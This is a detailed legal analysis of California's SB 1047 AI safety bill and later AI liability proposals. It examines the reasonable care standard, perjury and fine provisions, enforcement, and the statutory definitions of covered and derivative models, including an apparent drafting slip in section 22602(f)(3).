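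*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains the final change, to a standard of reasonable care. Its author, Nathan Calvin, was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that because models can behave unexpectedly and developers can't foresee every harm, the bill should focus on testing and reducing risk. Reasonable care was also the most common standard in existing tort law.

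Reasonable assurance depends on how confident a developer can justifiably be in the result, while reasonable care depends on what the developer did. A developer that runs every known test and still can't tell whether its model is dangerous couldn't honestly offer reasonable assurance, but it might well be able to show reasonable care in its testing. Financial auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence, which suggests that the older assurance standard would have been demanding.

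Brookings similarly concludes that the change probably made safety less rigorous but the law more certain, because judges have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. It also thinks talk of proof and guarantees helped get the earlier standard removed. If so, a misreading of that standard helped weaken the bill. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, accepted that the August compromises weakened the bill's protections "somewhat", but still thought it was the best light-touch bill anyone was likely to get.

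The gain in certainty was smaller than it looks. Centuries of cases about barges and surgeons don't tell a developer how many weeks to spend trying to break its own model. The final text tried to help by listing four considerations for a court:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models
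- the rigour of the developer's work on investigating and managing risks

All four were "relevant but not conclusive".

A commenter on *In Support of SB 1047*, a blog post by the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson, predicted that companies would all file much the same plan, because the best defence after a disaster is to have done what everyone else did. If the shared plan had a flaw, every company would fail in the same way. The comparison with other developers does create that incentive. But the considerations weren't conclusive, and under the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper* a court could find a whole industry careless.

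Reasonable care also didn't govern every duty in the final bill. The ban on release applied "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, without mentioning care. A developer that tested diligently but missed a serious danger might have met its duty of care and still broken the ban. A court could have avoided this by reading "unreasonable risk" to mean a risk that the developer knew or should have known about. Both readings are plausible, so opponents could have raised this uncertainty without claiming that the bill required a guarantee.

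### One researcher's reading of the final bill

*My takes on SB-1047* (leogao, 2024), posted on the forum LessWrong on 9 September, is by an AI researcher who read the whole bill before signing a letter of support. It explains reasonable care as the cost-benefit analysis a reasonable person would have done. For example, driving at a normal speed causes some accidents, but reasonable care doesn't require people to drive at 2 miles per hour. This is the Hand formula in words, with the benefits of driving counted as part of B.

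The post then applies the idea to an openly released model. A developer tests the model thoroughly and finds that it can't help anyone make a bioweapon. Years later, someone invents much better scaffolding (software that extends what a model can do) and uses it with the model to make a bioweapon. The post concludes that the developer wouldn't be liable, because it couldn't reasonably have anticipated the breakthrough. That is right if the breakthrough is a real surprise, but the bill required developers to describe how their testing accounted for later modifications, including combining the model with other software, and to re-evaluate their safeguards every year. Developers therefore had to anticipate ordinary progress in scaffolding.

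Elsewhere in the post, leogao made the same mistake as the bill's opponents, writing that a protocol had to explain why the developer believed it was "not possible" to use the model to cause critical harm. The final text required protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care, and the post's own example of the careful driver shows why that is different. The mistake had little effect on leogao's conclusion that the bill was "quite mild" and the standard too weak to prevent AI from killing everyone.

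The other term leogao asked a law professor about was "materially contribute". According to the post, this is a strict test of causation, met only if the harm would not have happened without the model. Halving the cost of making a bioweapon probably wouldn't count, because a determined terrorist would pay double. A hundredfold reduction probably would, as would advice that human experts refuse to give.

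The bill's general test covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model, while "materially contribute" appeared only in an exclusion for models combined with other software. leogao's strict test may or may not fit "materially enabled". "Enable" can mean "make possible", which supports the strict reading. But the June text had covered only harms that were "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, and the legislature later dropped those words. English courts have also used "material contribution" to help some claimants who can't prove that they would have escaped harm without the defendant's act. Calvin drew the line lower than leogao. In his example, the developer escapes liability if an attacker could have built a dangerous model just as easily and access to the developer's model "didn't help". Halving the cost of a weapon would help, and a court could well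 have treated that help as material. The post did warn that the term was less established than reasonable care.

The longest argument in the comments concerned the exclusion for information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". The critic who confused access with knowledge was still right that supporters were wrong to say public information never counted. Calvin's overview confirms that the August amendment deliberately narrowed the exclusion to stop covering information that only people with highly specialised skills could access. His example was a model that pieces together a bioweapon from obscure virology papers.

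A reply to the critic was that the exclusion was still generous, because models too small for the bill to cover already gave ordinary people access to most published knowledge. The bill's text supports this reply, since the exclusion refers to sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". An answer from a smaller model could therefore count as a source, and the exclusion would have broadened as small models improved.

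Neither side could settle whether a paper is accessible to an ordinary person who can download it but can't understand it. Another commenter suggested that if a model explains the jargon, the exclusion no longer decides the case, and the next question is whether the attacker could have hired a human expert instead. This is a sensible reading of the bill, because harm outside the exclusion still has to meet the causation test. The critic replied that someone who makes excellent biology videos isn't liable when a viewer builds a weapon, so the developer of an equally good model shouldn't be either. That is an argument about what the law should be. Under the bill as written, the Attorney General would also have had to prove that the developer broke one of its duties, and explaining biology well was not in itself a breach.

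Another commenter asked whether $500 million of fraud with cloned voices would be a critical harm. Someone answered that a voice-cloning model would probably cost too little to be covered. A more direct answer is in the definition, which applied the $500 million figure to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to certain harmful acts by models working with limited human oversight. Fraud by people using a voice model as a tool fits neither category, so it could have counted only under the catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security".

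### Whether tort law already applied

Supporters could argue that the bill asked for little if developers already owed reasonable care. Wiener told Andreessen Horowitz in July 2024 that developers already faced liability under existing law. Aaronson wrote that the bill let people sue a company whose carelessness led to catastrophe, "which was presumably already true". Brookings described the bill as mostly a clarification of what reasonable care meant for the largest models. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (7 August 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, including the law professor Lawrence Lessig, similarly called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

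The supporters were right about the general duty, since section 1714(a) was already in force and has no exception for AI. But negligence law only compensates people after an injury, and it didn't oblige any developer to publish a protocol, hire an auditor or report an incident. Brookings describes the audits immediately after suggesting that the bill created no new burdens of this kind. A researcher can reasonably call these duties light, but saying they were already law is a misreading.

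Andreessen Horowitz made this point in its reply to Wiener, along with a weaker one about contracts. The firm argued that existing liability is limited because contracts govern most software use, and that courts bar negligence claims for pure economic loss in deference to those contracts. Pure economic loss means losing money without injury to a person or damage to property. The firm cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), in which the California Supreme Court refused to let a borrower sue his bank for negligence in handling his request to change his loans.

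The rule in *Sheen* has little to do with the harms SB 1047 was mainly about. People killed by a biological weapon have suffered physical injury, and most would have no contract with the developer. A stronger example for the firm would have been an attack that closes a port and costs thousands of businesses their income without physically damaging anything. Those businesses would probably have no negligence claim even without a contract, because the same court held in 2019 that firms near a large gas leak couldn't recover purely economic losses. SB 1047 might have let the Attorney General recover money for such losses, which would have been new.

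The final text also voided any contract term by which a developer tried to waive its liability under the bill, or to shift it to customers in exchange for access to the model. Developers could otherwise have tried to pass the risk on through their terms of service.

Legal scholars see a larger gap between owing a duty and paying for a catastrophe. In a 2024 RAND primer, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that tort law already poses a significant legal risk to developers who don't take adequate precautions. They also found it very uncertain how courts would treat misuse by third parties, and states might take very different approaches. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued the same year that ordinary negligence law would do too little to reduce catastrophic risk. A company can't pay damages greater than its assets and insurance, so the threat of a lawsuit is no stronger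 for a trillion-dollar disaster than for one just large enough to bankrupt it. Weil proposed strict liability for especially dangerous AI activities, and punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

Although Weil's argument weakens the supporters' claim, it strengthens the case for the bill. If lawsuits after the event can't deter the worst outcomes, that is a reason to impose duties beforehand, and SB 1047 would have added those duties to tort law.

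The hardest case under either system is a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run and modify it. A commenter on Aaronson's post argued that no developer could test for every modification strangers might make, so the bill would in effect outlaw publishing a covered model. Aaronson answered with an example in which one person trains a model that could start a pandemic, teaches it to refuse requests to do so, and publishes the weights. A second person removes the refusals with a day's computing and publishes the result, which a third uses to kill ten million people. Aaronson thought the first two had done something like reckless endangerment, and that stopping the first from publishing was "the intended effect" of liability.

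The commenter treated a duty of reasonable care as an absolute duty. Brookings cites evidence that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If no safeguard survives publication, taking reasonable care means deciding whether to publish at all. That decision depends on how much harm the model could do without safeguards and how much good its release would do. The bill would therefore have stopped the release of some covered models but not others, and a jury applying ordinary negligence law might have divided them in much the same way.

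### The standards in the 2026 proposals

Legislators in 2026 have not settled on one liability standard. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal bill that would cover the most advanced models and override state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would create a duty of care and require companies to design their products "with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks".

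The two phrases could lead to different results. Under a duty of care, a court usually compares what a company did with what a reasonable company would have done. A duty to design with a certain goal might be easier to meet, because a company could show that it had the goal even if it pursued it badly. The negotiators had not published a text by 14 September, so any claim then about exactly what the bill would require was a forecast.

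Other proposals make it easier to sue without necessarily changing the standard. In October, Representative Lori Trahan put forward a draft bill, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That could mean strict liability, or it could mean keeping negligence and changing who can sue or who has to prove what. A 2025 California bill took the second approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill would stop developers and users of AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously. An injured person would still have had to prove the rest of the case.

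Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a bill that would let people sue developers for negligence, under strict liability or for breach of warranty. They could claim for financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury, including some losses that the rule in *Sheen* keeps out of negligence cases. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the claimant wouldn't have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. This could matter for AI because a claimant may find it hard to show how else a developer could have trained a model.

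New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 has the toughest standard of these proposals. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that it would treat chatbots as consumer products and require providers to ensure that using them "does not cause injury to a user". A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. By contrast, another New Jersey bill, A5090, would give companies a defence if they made reasonable efforts to prevent violations. A5607 passed its first committee on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention, and was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November.

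A5607 comes close to making developers guarantee safety, which critics wrongly said SB 1047 would do. Even a company that tested its chatbot as thoroughly as possible would have to pay if the bill's conditions for liability were met. A researcher reading the bill should check whether those conditions include a defect, as product liability normally does, or only an injury caused by using the chatbot. The quoted duty is narrower than SB 1047's in one respect, because it protects only users. If someone used a chatbot to help plan an attack, the victims would not be users and might have to rely on ordinary negligence.

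## Reading penalties and enforcement: perjury, fines and who may sue

A liability standard determines whether a developer has broken the law. The enforcement clauses set out who can sue, what the court can order and whether anyone could go to prison. People on both sides of the SB 1047 debate got these clauses wrong. Opponents warned that developers could be jailed for failing to foresee misuse, and the bill's author wrote that the state could sue only after a catastrophe.

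### The perjury clause

In California, a person commits perjury by wilfully making a statement they know is false about something that matters, either under oath or in a document signed "under penalty of perjury". This can happen outside a courtroom, for example in a signed tax return. The maximum sentence is four years.

Until August 2024, SB 1047 required a senior officer of each developer to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying with its safety duties. The June text also required the certification to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, and to assess the risk that the safety and security protocol would fail to prevent them. The official digest in an April version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) described the bill as expanding "the scope of the crime of perjury". Legislative lawyers routinely use this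 phrase when a bill adds a document that people must sign under penalty of perjury. A researcher who had not seen the phrase before could easily have thought that the bill created a new crime.

Y Combinator, a prominent investor in start-ups, signed a letter against the bill with about 140 AI start-ups. According to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, the letter warned that the perjury clause could put developers in jail merely because they hadn't foreseen how someone would misuse their software. That is a misreading, because perjury requires stating something you know to be false, and failing to foresee a misuse isn't the same as lying about it.

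The Chamber of Progress made the same mistake in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. In its example, a criminal writes malware and uses an AI model to write the harmless-looking email that delivers it. The association thought the developer might face a perjury investigation, as if the police went after Ford over a bank robber's Mustang. But the developer had sworn nothing about that email. The association also accused Wiener of denying that the bill threatened prison. In a letter of 20 May, Wiener (2024) had made a narrower claim, that it threatened nobody with prison "based on the training or deployment of any models". This was accurate because the bill's only crime was lying to the state.

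Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who co-founded the Google Brain team, raised a more serious worry in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024). He asked how a team could declare under penalty of perjury what harms its model might cause when leading researchers don't know. He understood that perjury requires an intent to lie, and suggested that developers take expert advice to show they had no such intent. But he also imagined an aggressive prosecutor convincing a jury, years later, that a developer's safeguards had not been "reasonable". This mixes up two kinds of case. A perjury trial would be about what the officer knew on the day of signing. A civil suit would decide whether the safeguards were reasonable, and it could cost the company money but couldn't send anyone to prison. Ng's concern about hindsight is fair in the civil case.

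Wiener replied to Y Combinator on 1 July that perjury requires an intentional lie, so good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model's performance don't count. He was right about the law, but he was less fair to Andreessen Horowitz, which had said the bill would impose "in some cases criminal liability". Wiener called this misleading, even though he acknowledged that people who intentionally lied to the government would face criminal liability.

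### Swearing to a prediction

In its reply of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury but objected to what officers would have to swear to. Most sworn documents deal with facts, such as a taxpayer's income, but here an officer would have to describe how much harm a model might reasonably cause and how likely its safeguards were to fail. The firm argued that officers would have to guess which risks to include, and might face prosecution for leaving out a severe but unlikely one. The officers' lawyers would therefore tell them to list everything, making the document less informative. The firm cited research on corporate filings, which found that beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

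The fear of prosecution is the weaker part of this argument. The firm was right that "wilfully" in California means little more than acting on purpose, but a prosecutor would also have to prove that the officer knew the document was false. An officer who leaves out a risk because it seems remote doesn't have that knowledge.

Section 125 of the Penal Code, however, gives the firm some support. It treats an unqualified statement of something a person doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. Courts still excuse an honest belief that turns out to be wrong, but an officer who flatly certified compliance with no idea whether it was true would have been at risk. The obvious way to avoid that risk was to state every doubt in the certification, as the firm expected officers to do.

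The firm also complained that developers would have to certify risks before their products reached the market. That seems mistaken, since the June text set the first deadline at 30 days after release.

A hostile prosecution was also possible. Brookings reports warnings that an ambitious prosecutor could misuse the clause, but says perjury charges are rare and convictions rarer, because intent is hard to prove. That would reassure an officer worried about prison more than one worried about an investigation, which can be expensive and damaging even if no charges follow. Someone could reasonably oppose the clause for any of these reasons without claiming that it punished bad forecasts. However, Brookings also suggests that a deliberate lie about safeguards against mass casualties might deserve criminal punishment.

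The August amendments removed the perjury penalty and turned the certification into a signed statement of compliance sent to the Attorney General. Calvin wrote that the bill imposed no new criminal liability and that existing law on false documents would apply. Fortune reported the change as a civil penalty replacing a criminal one, and Brookings described it similarly.

The bill's final text contained no fine specifically for a false statement of compliance, and California's existing law on false documents is partly criminal. Section 115 of the Penal Code makes it a felony to knowingly file a false "instrument" in a public office, and lawyers could have argued about whether a statement of compliance was one. Supporters could accurately say that the bill itself no longer created any criminal liability, but an officer who lied might still have broken an older law.

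### How large the fines could be

Section 22606 of the final bill capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for any later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill again used market prices for computing, so a company that trained more cheaply on its own chips would not have lowered its maximum fine.

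The June text used a broader base to calculate penalties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the percentages then applied to the whole cost of developing the model except labour. A company that spent $100 million on computing and $20 million on data would have faced a penalty of up to $12 million for a first violation.

The maximum penalty is harder to work out when a developer breaks several duties at once. Suppose a company with a $100 million model neglects cybersecurity, testing and the shutdown capability, and each failure causes damage. If a court treated this as a single violation, the maximum would be $10 million. If it counted three first violations, the maximum would be $30 million, and if it counted the second and third as "subsequent", $70 million. The bill didn't define a violation for this purpose, so a lawyer could have argued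 for any of the three.

The training cost of a fine-tuned model is similarly unclear. If a company spends $20 million fine-tuning someone else's model, which cost $100 million to train, 10% of the training cost could be $2 million or $12 million, depending on whether the original training counts.

Besides fines, the Attorney General could seek damages, punitive damages and legal costs, which section 22606 did not cap. A court could hold related companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability in a way that would frustrate recovery.

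Separate fines, capped at a total of $10 million for related violations, applied to auditors and to operators of computing clusters. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, puts developers who break the whistleblower rules in the same group, with fines of $50,000 per violation. Under the final bill, those developers instead faced the penalty already in the Labor Code. The clause on auditors seems to contain a numbering error. It singles out the paragraph about publishing audit reports, but the drafters almost certainly meant the next one, which bans auditors from lying in them. A dishonest auditor would still have been liable, because the clause also covered intentional violations of the other paragraphs.

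### Whether the state had to wait for a catastrophe

In the same letter of 1 July, Wiener tried to reassure start-ups about civil liability. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer failed to evaluate its model or reduce catastrophic risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill-tracking service LegiPlex lists amendments on 20 June and 3 July, so the June version is the one to check his claim against.

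The Assembly committee's summary of that text doesn't support Wiener's claim. The Attorney General could ask for an injunction, damages, a full shutdown or the deletion of a model in response to harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Harm can fall far short of a catastrophe, and an imminent risk hasn't yet caused any. The summary lists the 10% and 30% fines separately, without requiring harm or an imminent risk. Brookings also says that until August the Attorney General could sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Wiener therefore misread his own bill, on a point that mattered to any company working out its legal risk.

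The August amendments, which Anthropic had requested, brought the bill closer to his description. Developers could now be fined only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The wording was still ambiguous, because "imminent" might apply only to "risk" or to both "risk" and "threat". If it applied only to "risk", the Attorney General could have sought a fine over a more distant threat.

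Section 22606 set no such condition for injunctions. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gives the example of a court ordering a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability before any critical harm occurs. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so a missed deadline would rarely have been enough. The amendments also removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion, but a court could still order "any other relief" it considered appropriate.

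Some people who wanted a stronger bill then exaggerated what it had lost. An article in Tech Policy Press claimed that the Attorney General could sue a developer only after a model caused harm. Brookings wrote that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. The final text contradicts both, because it allowed suits for injunctions even when no harm had occurred, and fines for harm much smaller than critical harm.

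### The $500 million figure

Readers of the bill had a similar argument online. A news article had said that developers would be liable if their system caused mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. One reader couldn't find that condition in the text, and another replied that it was in the definition of critical harm. The first reader then asked whether the state could fine a company whose self-driving car killed one person, if the bill covered the company's model and its safety protocol was much worse than its competitors'.

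Section 22606 could apply to a single death or damage to a single building, provided that a violation of the bill caused it. The $500 million damage threshold was part of the definition of critical harm, which determined what kind of risk a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent. The second reader was therefore right that a developer breached that duty only by being careless about a risk on that scale. But the harm that followed could be smaller, and some of the other duties, such as publishing the protocol, didn't depend on carelessness.

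The self-driving car is a difficult case because the violation must cause the harm. If the protocol was poor because it left out tests for biological weapons, the omission did not cause the crash. A theft is a clearer example. Suppose a developer neglects its cybersecurity duties, and criminals steal the model and use it to take $2 million from a bank's customers. If the Attorney General could prove that the poor security led to the theft, the developer of a $100 million model could owe a fine of up to $10 million.

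The bank's customers couldn't have sued under SB 1047, so Scott Aaronson was wrong to write that the bill let people sue over a catastrophe. The bill might still have helped the customers in an ordinary negligence case. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if they broke a statute and this caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. The customers would have had to show that a law about critical harm was also meant to prevent a $2 million theft, which might have been hard. Victims of a large attack on critical infrastructure would have had a stronger claim.

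### Fines in the laws that passed

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. Under both laws, the state's Attorney General seeks the fines, which are set as fixed sums instead of a share of training costs.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine for a developer | Does a fine require harm or danger? |
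|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% | No |
| SB 1047, final text | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Yes |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

The New York legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with fines of $10 million and $30 million, the same as SB 1047's for a $100 million model. The amendments cut both fines by 90%.

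For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is a hundredth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation. But under SB 53 the state can fine a large developer for never publishing its safety framework, even if nobody is in danger. Under the final text of SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued a developer that didn't publish its safety protocol, but couldn't have won a fine without showing harm or danger.

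SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company whose reasonable, good-faith forecast turns out to be wrong therefore has a defence in the statute, and its officers don't have to sign the forecast under penalty of perjury.

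## Writing technical definitions into a statute

An AI safety law's duties and fines apply only to models that meet its definitions, so whoever writes the definitions largely decides what the law does. Researchers can help write them because terms such as "training" and "fine-tuning" come from their field.

People must be able to check in advance whether a definition applies to them. SB 1047's duties began before training, so a developer needed to know whether the definition would cover a model that didn't exist yet. The definition must also be hard to evade, for instance by splitting one training run between two companies, and it must still cover the right models after the technology has changed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted advice from the Congressional Research Service that a definition of AI should be broad enough to keep applying as the technology develops, yet narrow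 enough to make clear whom the law affects.

Legislators care about what a model can do, but nobody knows that for certain until someone has trained it. A company plans its computing budget before training, but that budget is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

### What counts as a model

Until June 2024, SB 1047 defined an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The wording closely follows the OECD's definition of an "AI system". To engineers, a model is the trained network itself, while a system is the product around it, which may include several models, a search tool and filters. *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047 was actually meant for systems, not models* (2024), an article from the research lab Answer.AI, said the definition was good but the term was wrong.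 It proposed changing "artificial intelligence model" to "artificial intelligence system" and "covered model" to "covered system".

The choice of word could decide whether the bill applied. Suppose a company builds an assistant from two models, each trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Neither model passes the 10²⁶ threshold, but the whole system does, at 1.2 × 10²⁶. Answer.AI's change would have made the bill's term match its definition, but it might also have moved duties from companies that train models to companies that build products with them.

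The 20 June version and the final text both applied the system definition to the phrase "artificial intelligence" and left "artificial intelligence model" undefined. A court could have looked to the definition of "model weight", a numerical parameter that training adjusts in a model. That definition suggests a model is the trained network, in which case the bill would not have covered the two-model assistant.

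### From performance to price

In March 2024 the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or one that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. The computing test mistakenly included the words "in 2024", which, read literally, could have limited it to models trained that year. According to a footnote in the Senate committee's analysis, the words were left over from earlier drafting, and Wiener had agreed to remove them.

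By May the words "in 2024" had moved to the performance test. The bill now covered a model if its developer could expect it to match what 10²⁶ operations would have achieved in 2024. This accounted for engineers getting more out of the same amount of computing each year. If efficiency doubled every year, a developer in 2027 would need only an eighth of 10²⁶ operations to match a 2024 model that had used the full amount, and the bill would still have covered the new model.

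The performance test was hard to apply before training a model. In May 2024 no company had announced a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, so a developer would have had to compare a model it hadn't trained with one that, as far as anybody knew, didn't exist. The text also didn't name the benchmarks or specify whether to compare against the best model that 10²⁶ operations could produce or an ordinary one.

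Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the test was anti-competitive, because a company that found a cheaper way to match the leaders would face the same compliance costs. Mowshowitz replied that the bill was meant to cover capable models, and computing power was only the best available proxy for capability. Chilson was right about the effect, but a safety law has good reason to treat two equally dangerous models alike.

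A fixed 2024 standard would also have covered a growing number of cheap models over time. The limited duty exemption was meant to deal with this by exempting developers whose models were no more capable than ones already shown to be safe. Without the exemption, which the legislature removed on 20 June, a performance test would have been much harder on small developers, but the legislature had already dropped the test by then.

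The 5 June amendments replaced it with a price. A model now had to use more than 10²⁶ operations *and* more than $100 million of computing at market rates. If *p* is the market price of 10²⁶ operations in millions of dollars, the bill covered a training run of *C* operations when

C > 10²⁶ and C > 10²⁶ × (100 / p)

Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, complained that the $100 million price test made the computing figure almost irrelevant. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented older chips. At $70 million, the real threshold was already about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and if the price fell to $25 million, it would be 4 × 10²⁶. From 2026 the bill would also raise the $100 million in line with inflation. The new definition would thus cover fewer models over time rather than more, as the old one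 would have. Better training methods would also make the models below the threshold more capable.

One advantage of the price test was that a company knows roughly what it is about to spend. The legislature improved the test slightly on 20 June. The earlier wording used the price of computing "at the time of training", but training can last for months while prices change. The new wording used the price at the start of training, so later price changes could not affect the result of the test.

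From 2027, the August text would have let a state agency revise the computing figure but not the $100 million. Mowshowitz pointed out in his guide to the text that the agency could therefore raise the effective threshold but not lower it. A model had to meet both thresholds to be covered, so if $100 million bought 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, lowering the computing figure to 10²⁵ would have changed nothing.

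### The derivative-model loophole

A statute that sets a threshold for new models also needs a rule for models built on existing ones. Until 5 June, the bill treated a modified copy of a model as a "derivative" however much training someone added, and it placed the main safety duties only on developers of models that weren't derivatives. Mowshowitz had called this a loophole. A company could download a free model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and train it with 2 × 10²⁶ more. It would have supplied over 90% of the computing, but it would have none of those duties because its model was a derivative. The original developer would have none either, because its model was too small.

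If the original model was instead large enough for the bill to cover, its developer could be responsible for a model that somebody else had almost entirely remade. People on both sides of the debate therefore had reason to dislike the loophole, which let some powerful models escape the bill and put companies that published open models at risk.

The table shows how much fine-tuning would have moved responsibility to the new developer under each proposal or version.

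| Rule | Original model used 10²⁶ operations | Original model used 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz's proposal: 25% of the original computing or 10²⁶, whichever is lower | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 5 June: more than 25% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 20 June: a fixed amount | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Final: the fixed amount, costing more than $10 million | 3 × 10²⁵, or more if computing is cheap | The same |

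The 5 June text adopted only half of the proposal, leaving out the cap of 10²⁶ operations. A company could therefore have fine-tuned a very large model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the bill's main threshold, and the result would still have counted as a derivative.

A percentage also requires the person doing the fine-tuning to know how much computing the original developer used, which companies often keep secret. The 5 June amendments therefore required developers to give that figure to people who could fine-tune their models, "so we can divide by four", as Mowshowitz put it. The fixed figure of 3 × 10²⁵ made this disclosure unnecessary.

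In August the legislature added the $10 million minimum. Calvin explained that it would permanently protect smaller open-source projects, because no agency could change it. At Clark's price of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have cost $21 million to reach, so any project that reached it would also have met the dollar minimum. At a price below about $33 million for 10²⁶ operations, a project could have reached the computing threshold without spending $10 million, and the minimum would have exempted it.

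Under the final text, three unconnected companies could still each spend $8 million fine-tuning the same model in turn without any of them becoming a developer. In his overview, Calvin describes this as deliberate, since someone who downloads an open model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had. He expected ordinary legal principles to cover companies that coordinated to avoid the threshold.

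A company could also have trained a model just below the main threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose it used 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a second company then trained the model further with 5 × 10²⁵. The total would be 1.4 × 10²⁶, but neither company would have exceeded the threshold itself. The second company's work wouldn't count as "fine-tuning" either, because the bill defined that as further training of a covered model or a covered model derivative. A court might have added the two runs together, but the definitions didn't require it to.

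### An apparent slip in section 22602(f)(3)

The $10 million minimum also seems to have caused the gap for cheaply fine-tuned copies mentioned earlier. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June text treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and as a new covered model if it used that many or more. The two definitions overlapped at exactly 3 × 10²⁵, but together they covered every fine-tuned copy of a covered model.

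The California Legislature's enrolled bill adds a cost condition to both definitions in almost identical words. To be a new covered model, a copy needs at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning, at a cost that "exceeds ten million dollars". To be a derivative under section 22602(f)(3), it needs no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, again at a cost that "exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, the bill sorts fine-tuned copies like this:

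| Fine-tuning | Costs more than $10 million | Costs $10 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | New covered model | Neither |
| Fewer operations | Derivative | Neither |

At Clark's price, a $1 million fine-tune uses about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, far too few to make a new covered model. It also costs too little to be a derivative under (f)(3). The same would be true of almost any fine-tuning meant to remove a model's safeguards, which can cost a few dollars.

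It is hard to see why anyone would want this result. The original developer would be responsible for copies on which somebody else had spent $15 million, but not for cheap modifications that left its own work almost untouched. The category would also have disappeared as computing got cheaper. At Clark's price, only fine-tunes of between about 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations would qualify as derivatives. Once 10²⁶ operations cost less than about $33 million, any fine-tune below 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost less than $10 million, so none would qualify.

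The obvious correction, changing "exceeds" to "does not exceed", would leave a gap. A fine-tune that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations and cost $14 million would use too little compute to be a new covered model and cost too much to be a derivative. The opposite of "A and B" is "not A *or* not B", so the definition of a derivative should have covered copies that fell below *either* threshold. A simpler version would be "any fine-tuned copy of a covered model that is not itself a covered model".

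Even that wording would have been better without a second dollar figure. The bill adjusted the amounts in its definition of a covered model for inflation, but the adjustment applied only to "this subdivision", and the definition of a derivative was in the next subdivision, so the two $10 million figures would have started to differ in 2026.

Nobody seems to have pointed out the problem publicly. The California Legislature's version of 22 August has the same words, so they were in the bill when both houses passed it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated them in its summary without comment, while another firm, Pillsbury, left the cost condition out of its account of derivatives. Mowshowitz read the whole bill for his guide and wrote that fine-tunes costing less than $10 million remained the original developer's responsibility. That is almost certainly what the drafters meant,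 but (f)(3) gives the opposite result. His section-by-section reading quotes the definition of a covered model in full but skips the definition of a derivative.

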